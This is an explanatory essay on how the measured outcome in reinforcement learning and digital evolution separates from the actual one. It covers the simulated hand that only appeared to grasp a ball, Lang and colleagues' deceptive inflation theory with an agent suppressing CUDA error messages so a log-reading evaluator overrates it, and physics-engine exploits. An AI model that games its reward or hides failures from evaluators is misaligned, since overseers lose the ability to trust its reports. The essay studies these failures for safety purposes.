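# Sensor Spoofing and Simulator Exploits: When the Measured Outcome Separates from the Actual One

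## What it means for a measured outcome to separate from the actual one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts comes to favor the actions that score well. The actual outcome is what the designer wants to happen, such as one toy brick resting on top of another. Training uses the measured outcome, which is whatever a sensor, a human judge, a test program or a simulator reports about the result. The method depends on the two agreeing, and they usually do. In some experiments they have separated, so that the measurement registered success when the intended result had not occurred.

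*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard vocabulary. An agent chooses actions, and everything outside the agent is its environment. At each time step the agent receives some description of the environment's state and acts on it; one step later it receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Rewards can come from a formula that a programmer writes by hand or from a reward model, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes as a model that learns the user's intentions from feedback.

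The textbook treats a robot's sensors, its motors and the computation of its reward as part of the environment, by the convention that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside the agent. The agent's actions can still affect the measuring instruments, because those actions change the environment the instruments are in. For example, a robot arm cannot set its camera's image to whatever would score best, but it can move in front of the lens.

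### One training step

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

Each step begins with the policy, a neural network that takes in the angles and speeds of nine joints (six in the arm, three in the fingers), the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the point where the fingertips would meet. It outputs nine joint velocities, and the training program adds random noise to them so that the arm also tries movements the policy would not yet produce on its own. The simulator then calculates the new positions of the arm and the bricks, and a reward function converts them into a number. In one version, this was 1 for stacked bricks, 0.25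 for a first brick held at least 3 centimeters above the table, and 0 otherwise. The program stores the old state, the action, the reward and the new state in a memory.

Learning draws on that memory. A second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a random batch of stored steps, the program moves the critic's estimate toward

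$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi'(s')),$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards, and $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are slowly updated copies of the critic and the policy. Then the program shifts the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, and the next step begins.

The chain runs from action to state of the world, to measurement, to computed reward, to a change in the policy. In this design, the reward affects the policy only in the last step and is not one of the policy's inputs. Deleting the reward function after training would therefore not have changed how the arm moved.

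### Where the chain can break

The sensor may misreport the world. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. They write the true reward in state $s$ as $\dot R(s)$ and the observed reward as

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

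where the corruption function $C_s$ stands for whatever the state does to the signal. In most rooms $C_s$ leaves the reward alone. In the shower it turns every value into 1. Training sees only $\hat R$, and so strengthens showering. Behavior that makes a sensor or a viewer report a result that did not occur goes by the name of sensor spoofing, and the term implies no intent: a simulated hand that only appears to grasp a ball, because it hovers between the ball and the camera, has spoofed the viewer whether or not anything in its network represents a viewer.

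Without further information, the agent cannot tell that the measured and actual outcomes have separated. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing any world whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a second world, in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function makes the observed rewards the same as in the first. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, but its true rewards in the two always add up to the same total, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. If every corruption function is possible, no agent can bring its worst-case shortfall in true reward below half that of the worst policy. The robot, for example, cannot tell from its rewards whether the faulty reading is in the shower or the kitchen. A researcher therefore has to check the result in a second way before concluding that the measured and actual outcomes have separated.

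The other break comes earlier in the chain, when training uses a simulator that misrepresents physics. The measurement can then be accurate about a state that no real body could reach. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A simulator exploit is behavior like this that scores well only because the simulator departs from the physics or rules it was meant to model. Krakovna and colleagues trace such cases to assumptions about the simulator that the designer may never have made explicitly.

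The best-known mishap from the Lego experiments involved neither break. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over, because a grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick." They give little more detail apart from a video, but Krakovna and colleagues gave a fuller account three years later. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the hand was not touching the block. Stacking the red block on the blue one raises that face, but so does turning the red block upside down where it lies, which is much easier.

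The measurement in this case was accurate. Popov and colleagues computed their rewards from the simulator's own record of where things were, and the bottom face really was high. The trick doesn't need faulty physics either, since a real arm could flip a real brick. The problem was that the formula rewarded the wrong thing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a better formula would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

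The literature does not always distinguish these cases. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the broad term "reward hacking" for any agent that performs well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one, including the shower, the sliding walker and the flipped brick. Everitt and colleagues also group sensor faults with badly chosen rewards. Their function $C$ cannot distinguish them because it records only that two numbers differ, not why. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reserves "wireheading" for interference with the measurement process and treats it as a subset of reward hacking. It separates the two for a practical reason, which is that a better formula can fix a bad one, but tampering calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

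A decent general way to sort cases is by what would fix the fault. A waterproof sensor would fix the shower robot, and a more accurate physics engine would fix the sliding walker, but better sensing or physics would not have stopped the arm from flipping the brick.

### What training selects and what the policy tracks

Knowing where the chain broke tells us what training favored. For the flipped brick, training strengthened whatever behavior raised the computed reward, which depended on the height of one face. The selected quantity is the one that training favored when it kept or strengthened behaviors. It may differ from the tracked quantity, which is the one that the finished policy's behavior adjusts to secure when circumstances change.

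A measured outcome can separate from the actual one because many things are correlated during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a clear example from a game with a coin in every level. During training the coin was always at the far end, so running to the end also collected the coin. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agent still ran toward the end of the level and often skipped the coin. Training had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the agent had learned to pursue something else that had always coincided with getting it.

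Training is also more likely to produce some policies than others that score equally well. The essay *Models Don't Get Reward* points out that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, tends to find solutions surrounded by other fairly good ones. Training is therefore less likely to reach a policy if a slightly clumsier version of it would earn a terrible reward, even if the policy itself scores well.

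There are four main possibilities for what a policy trained on a measurement has learned to do. Suppose a program gives a real robot arm a reward of 1 whenever an overhead camera's image shows a red brick on a blue one. If the policy tracks the actual outcome, it would keep stacking bricks properly even if it could trick the camera. If it tracks the measured outcome, holding a red brick close to the lens, so that it covers the right part of the image, would work as well as stacking. If it tracks the reward number itself, it would take any route to a higher number, including bypassing the camera and overwriting the file that holds the score. Or it might track none of these, and only repeat a routine that earned reward in the past or respond to a narrow cue, like the edge of the blue brick. On video, a policy of this last kind can look as cunning as the others as long as conditions stay as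 they were in training.

### Changing one thing at a time

All four candidates predict the same movements, so watching the arm under ordinary conditions will not tell them apart. To distinguish them, an experimenter can change one candidate while holding the others fixed and see which one the arm adjusts its movements to preserve.

Psychologists have long used a version of this, which *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) calls the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which quantity an organism is keeping steady and then disturbs it. The guess is probably right if the organism's behavior cancels the effect of the disturbance, and wrong if the disturbance has its full effect. Powers and colleagues give the example of beavers, which seem to build dams to quiet the sound of rushing water rather than to stop water from escaping. When researchers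 played that sound through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. According to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, they did so even when the loudspeaker stood on dry concrete.

A household thermostat is a simpler example. In *Top 11 Things You Didn't Know About Saving Energy at Home* (2012), the US Department of Energy warns that a lamp or television near an air conditioner's thermostat can make the unit run longer than necessary, because the thermostat senses the appliance's heat. The actual outcome is the temperature of the room, and the measured outcome is the temperature at the sensor. The two normally match, so we can't tell from a comfortable room which one the thermostat follows.

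Powers and colleagues give the algebra of such a feedback loop. With the constants set to 1, the sensed value $p$ settles at

$$p = \frac{G}{1+G}\,r + \frac{D}{1+G},$$

where $r$ is the setting, $D$ is the outside disturbance and $G$ is the loop gain, which expresses how strongly the system's output acts back on its own input. As $G$ grows, $p$ approaches $r$ and the disturbance drops out. Now switch on the lamp, and suppose that it adds $L$ degrees at the sensor and next to nothing elsewhere. The sensor reads $p = T + L$, where $T$ is the temperature of the room. The loop still brings $p$ back to $r$, so the room must settle near $T = r - L$. With a setting of 25 degrees and a lamp worth 2, the reading returns to 25 and the room cools to about 23. The system gave up the actual outcome to keep the measured one.

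The reverse change confirms this. If the sensor is sealed in a box that stays at 25 degrees while the room heats up, the air conditioner stays off. A timer that ran the unit every afternoon would correspond to a mere routine. It might keep the room just as pleasant on typical summer days, but neither the lamp nor the box would affect it. The manufacturer presumably kept the sensor-based design because it makes rooms comfortable, so it was selected for its effect on room temperature, even though the device tracks the sensor's reading.

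*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a complication by altering the same device in a different way. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects on the world. If a heater is rewired so that it cools, the existing thermostat does not adapt. It keeps calling for "heat" and makes matters worse, whereas its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts and the frozen policy generally does not. Tracking, as defined above, is a weaker property than agency. The thermostat corrects for a lamp or a heat wave without any redesign, so we can still ask what its corrections preserve.

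Their work does require, though, that the test give the agent a way to learn of the change. In one of their examples, a mouse stands between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other. Heading right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and heading left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter swaps the odds on the cheese and lets the mouse learn of the swap over repeated trials, it should start heading left. If the experimenter swaps them for a single trial, after the mouse's habits have formed and without any sign it could perceive, it will still head right, however much it wants cheese.

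When testing a trained policy, the experimenter has to switch learning off, because if the policy adapts through further training, the result shows what training selects for but not what the policy tracked beforehand. The change also has to appear in the policy's inputs; otherwise, a failure to adjust is uninformative. The Lego arm's policy never received the reward as an input, so we can rule out the reward as what it tracked without running an experiment. Altering the reward after training could not have changed the arm's movements. At most, the policy could follow things it observed, such as the position of a brick, that had correlated with reward.

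## The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp

In a widely retold case of sensor spoofing, a robot that should have learned to grasp items instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. It matters here that a policy cannot respond to a measurement it does not receive as input. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described the case in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (June 13, 2017), which presented a new way of training agents from human judgments. They gave it as an example of one drawback of the method, which was that some agents learned policies that "trick the evaluators." Krakovna and colleagues, who reproduced the post's animation in 2020, describe a simulated hand hovering near a yellow ball on a platform.

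OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the evaluators to estimate depth. The lines changed the image without changing the simulated physics. Since this was enough to deal with what the post calls "this particular problem", the fault lay in the sensing, provided we count the camera and the person watching the video together as the sensor.

That is nearly everything OpenAI published about the case. The post does not give a success rate, the number of training runs, how many of them ended in hovering, or results from a test with the camera moved. It also leaves out whether the hand grasped the ball once the lines were in place. Later accounts have filled some gaps without new evidence. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, add that the hand never touched the ball, a detail that is not in OpenAI's post. Krakovna and colleagues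 credit the case to the research paper that the post announced, but none of that paper's eight simulated robot tasks involves grasping. The case is therefore good evidence that this can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### From pairs of clips to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is still the best guide to how OpenAI probably trained the hand. It describes a system that runs three processes at once to train agents on tasks whose reward is hard to write as a formula.

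One process runs the policy in the simulator and produces a stream of observations and actions. A second process cuts this stream into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two of them side by side. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them. If the person declines, the process discards the pair. Contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair.

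The remaining process fits a reward model to the choices. The model $\hat r(o,a)$ assigns a number to each moment of a clip, based on the observation $o$ and the action $a$. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to prefer the clip whose numbers add up to more. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

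If the rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second to 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73. The program then adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the database $D$ as probable as possible, by minimizing

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in D} \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1],$$

where the minus sign applies to both terms. Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if the person chose the second and one half for a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is the remainder. In the example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second. Whether the ball was really in the hand appears nowhere in the loss. It can affect the reward model only by affecting what the person chose.

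The full system also allows for a 10% chance that the person answered at random. It averages several reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the choices, and sends the person the pairs on which those models' predictions differ most.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy. For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that makes actions more probable when they led to more reward than expected and limits how much the policy can change in a single update. The reward came entirely from the reward model. To teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, OpenAI needed about 900 human choices, made in less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Training therefore selected for predicted approval, and a person had seen very little of the behavior.

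*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a different failure from the same project. An agent for the video game Pong hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win points, after the experimenters stopped collecting human choices early in training. The reward model had overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had judged. Collecting more choices can fix that problem, because a person watching Pong can see that nobody is scoring. With the hand, more choices from the same camera angle would have repeated the original mistake. The way the program selected pairs could even have hidden it. If evaluators consistently mistook hovering for grasping, the reward models' predictions about hovering would have converged, and the program would have sent fewer such clips for review.

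### What the two networks received

In the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues also used, the policy and the reward model both received images of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. In the robot tasks, the networks appear to have received only a list of numbers about the robot's body. The reward model for these tasks was a small network with two layers of 64 units. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes the tasks' standard rewards as quadratic functions of distances, positions and velocities, and its appendix describes them as polynomials of the network's "input features." OpenAI's post also includes a hand-written reward function for the backflip, which takes the robot's height directly from the first number in the observation.

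OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced a public version of the system, consisting of a reward model, an example agent and a web page where people compare clips. According to the instructions for this code, *rl-teacher*, even a server without a display must render video, because the human evaluators need clips to label.

OpenAI never published the inputs for the grasping task. If it resembled the other robot tasks, the policy received the positions of the hand's joints and of the ball, and camera images could affect it only through human judgments. A person judged the simulator's images of the moving hand, the program fitted the reward model to those judgments, and the reward model changed the policy. In that case, switching off the camera after training would not have changed how the hand moved.

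If the camera stayed in one place, hovering would not have required any information about a viewer. The policy only had to bring the hand to a certain distance from the ball, in a direction that happened to be toward the camera. The reward model could have distinguished hovering from grasping, since the coordinates would have shown the gap between hand and ball. But people had approved of both, so nothing in the data trained it to use that gap.

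If OpenAI had moved the camera after training, a policy that received only coordinates would have behaved as before, and people watching from the new angle would have seen the gap between the hand and the ball. That would have confirmed that the illusion depended on the viewpoint, but not what the policy tracked. Moving the ball would have been more informative, because it would have shown whether the policy tracked the ball's position and kept the hand at the same offset, or repeated a routine that returned the hand to the same spot. If the policy received images, as in the Atari games, moving the camera would have tested whether it adjusted to keep the hand in front of the ball.

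### How hovering can come first

A grasp requires the fingers to reach the right place and close at the right time, while hovering only requires the hand to stop somewhere along a line. A policy that starts with random movements will therefore probably hover many times before it grasps once.

Suppose that out of 1,000 early attempts, the hand waves uselessly in 979, hovers in front of the ball in 20 and grasps it in 1. Without the white lines, evaluators cannot tell hovering from grasping, and they prefer either one to waving 95% of the time. If waving has a reward of 0, the preference formula gives hovering and grasping a reward of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ each. In a crude model of the learning algorithm, each update multiplies every behavior's share by $e$ raised to its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, the shares of hovering and grasping grow 19-fold,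 and the share of waving doesn't change.

With the lines added, evaluators can see that the hovering hand has stopped short of the ball. They now prefer it to waving only 60% of the time, perhaps because it is at least close. Its reward falls to $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, which multiplies its share by 1.5. Grasping keeps its reward of 2.94.

| Invented example | Hovering, no lines | Grasping, no lines | Hovering, with lines | Grasping, with lines |
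|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| After 1 update | 27.6% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| After 2 updates | 84.3% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 26.1% |
| After 3 updates | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 86.8% |

Without the lines, hovering and grasping earn the same reward, so hovering stays 20 times as common as grasping, as it was at the start. Adding the lines makes grasping more common than hovering by the second update.

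Adding the lines late also helps. If hovering has reached 94.6%, as in the bottom row of the table, two updates under the new rewards would bring grasping to about 89%. Recovery would probably take longer in practice, because the robot system fits its reward model to all the choices collected so far, including the mistaken ones.

But the lines can't teach the hand to grasp if none of its attempts include a grasp. If the first 1,000 attempts had included no grasps, then after three updates with the lines the hand would hover in about 6% of attempts and wave about in the rest. The lines may have taught the hand to grasp or only removed the reward for appearing to grasp, and OpenAI's short account is compatible with either.

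### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

Christiano and colleagues had already run into a mild form of this problem. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalize large torques (turning forces at the joints). They removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. Their instructions to contractors included the rule "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The rule is sensible, but it does not help when someone is confident they saw a grasp that did not occur.

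Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of training on such judgments. They assume that the policy receives the full state of the world while the evaluator receives only a partial observation of it, which fits the hand if its policy received coordinates. Let $\vec s$ be the sequence of states in one attempt, $G(\vec s)$ its true value and $\vec O(\vec s)$ what the evaluator sees of it. From an observation $\vec o$, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$, the probability that the sequence $\vec s'$ lies behind it. The attempt then appears to be worth

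$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s').$$

Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore recovers the apparent value $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of the true value $G$. It favors the policy $\pi$ with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, even if another policy has a higher average true value, $J(\pi)$.

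The overestimation error of an attempt is $E^+(\vec s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s))$, and $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ is its average under the policy. Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by comparison with a reference policy. A policy exhibits it when

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) > \overline{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

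In words, evaluators overrate the policy by more than they overrate the reference policy, and it looks better to them.

The simulated hand could meet both conditions, as another invented example shows. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and everything else 0, and an evaluator who sees the hand overlap the ball is 80% sure it is a grasp. The best grasping policy available succeeds 70% of the time and visibly fumbles otherwise, so its true average is 0.7 and its apparent average is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. A policy that always hovers has a true average of 0 and an apparent average of 0.8. Both conditions hold because evaluators never overrate the grasping policy but overrate the hovering policy by 0.8.

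Their main theorem concerns cases where the state fully determines the observation. It compares a policy that is best by appearance but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not by appearance. The policy that is best by appearance must exhibit deceptive inflation, or else "overjustification," which means giving up true value to stop the evaluator from underrating it. Lang's blog post on *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives a short proof. For any policy,

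$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-,$$

where $\overline{E}^-$ is the average underestimation. Going from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. The left side grows, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

The theorem applies only if the policies rank differently by appearance than by truth, and it is not obvious that they did for the hand. If a perfectly reliable grasp was possible and looked exactly like hovering, it would have had the same apparent value of 0.8. Grasping would then have been among the best policies by appearance too, and the theorem would not apply. Training could still have settled on hovering because it came first, as in the table. Hovering may have won because it was more reliable than grasping or only because it was easier to find, and OpenAI published nothing that shows which.

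Lang and colleagues' own example uses a log instead of a camera. An agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. When the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to the agent having hidden a failed installation, and the remaining probability to it never having tried.

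Whether training favors hiding errors depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. Suppose, again with invented values, that a visible failure is worth −4 to the evaluator, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. If the evaluator assigns probability $p_{\text{hide}}$ to a silent log concealing a failure, it values that log at $-6\,p_{\text{hide}}$, which is better than −4 whenever $p_{\text{hide}}$ is below two thirds. Below that threshold, training favors hiding errors, because hiding improves the evaluation of a failed installation and doesn't change the log of a successful one. Lang and colleagues trained policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator, and the policies switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly at the predicted threshold.

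To correct for what the evaluator could not see, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the truly best policy in three of four settings, though they attribute one of the three to luck. Standard training had found it in none. The corrected algorithm failed in the fourth setting because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases.

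The same would hold for a hovering hand and a grasping hand that produce identical pictures. Even with a perfect model of the evaluators' beliefs, one could not infer separate values for the two behaviors from choices between such clips. The white lines changed the observation $\vec O$ itself, so the two behaviors looked different and people's choices could distinguish them.

### "Trick" and "fool"

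OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick" the evaluators, and Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "learned to fool" one. Lang and colleagues described the same case more neutrally, saying that the evaluators misinterpreted the hand's movement. All three accurately describe what happened to the evaluators. But tricking someone usually also means wanting them to believe something false, and nothing OpenAI published supports the claim that the hand's policy wanted this. If the policy received only coordinates, it had no information about the evaluators or what they could see, so it could not have adjusted its behavior to their beliefs.

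Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately do not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals, so the simulated hand qualifies. They include it in their survey, while noting that the AI was not explicitly aware of the evaluator. Lang and colleagues base deceptive inflation on this definition. In the blog post, Lang concedes that deception in this sense need not be intentional but defends the word, arguing that the end result is the same.

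That defense is reasonable for deciding whether to trust the video, since the evaluator is equally wrong in either case. It is less useful for predicting what the policy will do next. If the camera moved and the policy received that information through inputs it had learned to use, a policy aimed at appearing to grasp the ball would shift the hand into the new line of sight, while one that had only learned to hold the hand at a fixed offset from the ball would leave it there, with the gap visible.

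The ambiguity also complicates work on lie detectors for AI. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that the field currently lacks them. The hand would make a poor test case because it counts as deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition, but a detector that searched its network for a plan to mislead someone might correctly find none.

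## Reports of physics engines and test conditions exploited by evolution and learning

In the grasping case, people misread a picture of a simulated scene. A simulator can also get the physics wrong, and many of the best-known examples come from digital evolution, a way of designing programs or simulated bodies. A computer scores each candidate with a formula called a fitness function, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects stories of such experiments that surprised the people running them.

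Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand, because the researchers behind each chosen submission joined as co-authors. But the collection has no count of the ordinary runs in which nothing strange happened. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. Hand-picked stories can't establish that, and the researchers leave a study of how common it is to future work. The true rate could also be higher than the published record suggests, since researchers tend to fix such bugs and write up only the final, successful experiment. The stories are more useful as evidence of how the exploits work, and some are detailed enough to check.

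### Energy from the integrator

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of rigid blocks, and the small control networks that moved their joints. A typical population had 300 members. The program let each creature move for about ten simulated seconds and then scored its performance, using speed, for example, when the goal was swimming. The best fifth survived and produced offspring to fill the other places, with higher scorers producing more.

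Some early swimmers in Sims's simulator reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, which the simulator first used to calculate motion and which built up errors when something moved fast.

A simulator calculates the forces at one instant, moves everything forward by a short time step, and repeats. The explicit Euler method assumes that velocity and acceleration keep their starting values throughout each step. This is nearly true for slow, smooth motion, but when a part is about to reverse direction, the method moves it too far.

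A weight on a frictionless spring, which is much simpler than anything Sims simulated, shows how much energy this creates. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from its resting point, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which is higher for faster oscillation. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, so one Euler step of length $dt$ gives

$$x' = x + v\,dt, \qquad v' = v - \omega^2 x\,dt.$$

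The energy per unit of mass, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, ought to stay constant. When we put in the new values, the terms containing $xv$ cancel and leave

$$E' = (1 + \omega^2 dt^2)\,E.$$

The energy therefore grows at every step. On a graph of $v$ against $\omega x$, the true motion follows a circle, and each Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside.

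With a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a motion with $\omega = 10$ radians per second (about 1.6 swings a second) grows by 1% per step, or about 170% over one simulated second (100 steps). The energy of a motion with $\omega = 1$ grows by only about 1% in the same time. Cutting the step to 0.001 seconds would reduce the faster motion's gain to about 10% per second.

Unlike this spring, a swimmer loses energy to the water, and some of the surplus pushes its body forward. But the calculation still shows why quick twitches could outscore long, slow strokes. Sims made muscle strength proportional to a part's cross-section, while its mass grew with its volume, so small parts were strong for their weight and probably well suited to twitching.

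The simulator that Sims described in print that year used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. Its swimmers paddled, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. On *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project, Sims mentions a video of "bloopers" that includes some of the unexpected methods of cheating.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Collision code has to push overlapping objects apart, and it adds energy if it pushes harder than the impact justifies. Lehman and colleagues don't say exactly what was wrong with Sims's code. They report that after he patched both bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

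Some strange jumpers exploited the scoring formula rather than faulty physics. When Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump in a different simulator, he first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimeters tall that jumped about 7 centimeters, but some produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures now evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung its foot into the air. They scored almost ten times as high as the creatures that jumped. A real pole could do the same, so a better simulator would have made no difference. As with the flipped Lego brick, the formula rewarded the wrong thing, even after Krcah had corrected it once.

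### A body that changed the time step

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots from several materials. They hoped to produce more complex bodies than the simple ones, most made of rigid parts, that the field had been producing since Sims. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the robots instead shrank to a few cells.

To save computing time, the simulator set its time step according to the robot's body. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps, so robots with few cells got coarse steps. During a coarse step, a robot's bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program then corrected the impossible position with an upward force, which pushed the robot up without the robot using any energy. By repeatedly sinking and rebounding, the robot vibrated its way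 across the ground.

A hypothetical example shows why the length of the time step mattered so much. A cell that reaches the ground at 1 meter per second can sink up to 1 millimeter in a one-millisecond step and up to 10 millimeters in a ten-millisecond step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth. The longer step can therefore return 100 times as much energy, and the cell loses none of that energy while sinking.

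These robots made the simulation itself less accurate by having small bodies, whereas Sims's swimmers moved fast to exploit an error that was already there. Cheney and colleagues responded by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator calculated its time step. Lehman and colleagues say these changes were meant to make the results more realistic. They also show robots from the same system that crawled like inchworms or galloped a little like horses.

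### A braking force that rolled over to zero

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the equipment that slows aircraft to a stop after they land on a carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the plane quickly but gently. Feldt expected the evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

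Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The controllers were creating an enormous force. A number too large for the memory set aside for it can roll over to zero, as 65,536 does in a 16-bit integer. The simulator then sometimes recorded a force of zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and the controller received a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, although floating-point numbers that grow too large normally become infinity. Perhaps the program converted the force to an integer.

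They don't describe how Feldt repaired the simulator, but they say the episode led him to propose using evolution to look for bugs in software, and that this work helped found the field of search-based software engineering.

William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The top-scoring arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the new top-scoring arrangement violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

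### How a creature can exploit a bug without representing its score

In Sims's experiments, a creature could sense only the angles of its joints, contact with its surfaces and the direction of a light, and Sims switched these senses on or off to suit the task. None of these inputs gave the creature its speed or score, even though a twitching swimmer looks as if it has found out something about the simulator.

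With a population of 300, 60 creatures survived each generation and left 240 places to fill. If a twitching creature scored twice as high as each of the other 59, it would have about 8 offspring, and the others about 4 each. Many of its offspring would inherit the twitch, and mutations would make some twitch faster. The exploit could spread and improve this way even if every creature only moved its joints in a fixed rhythm.

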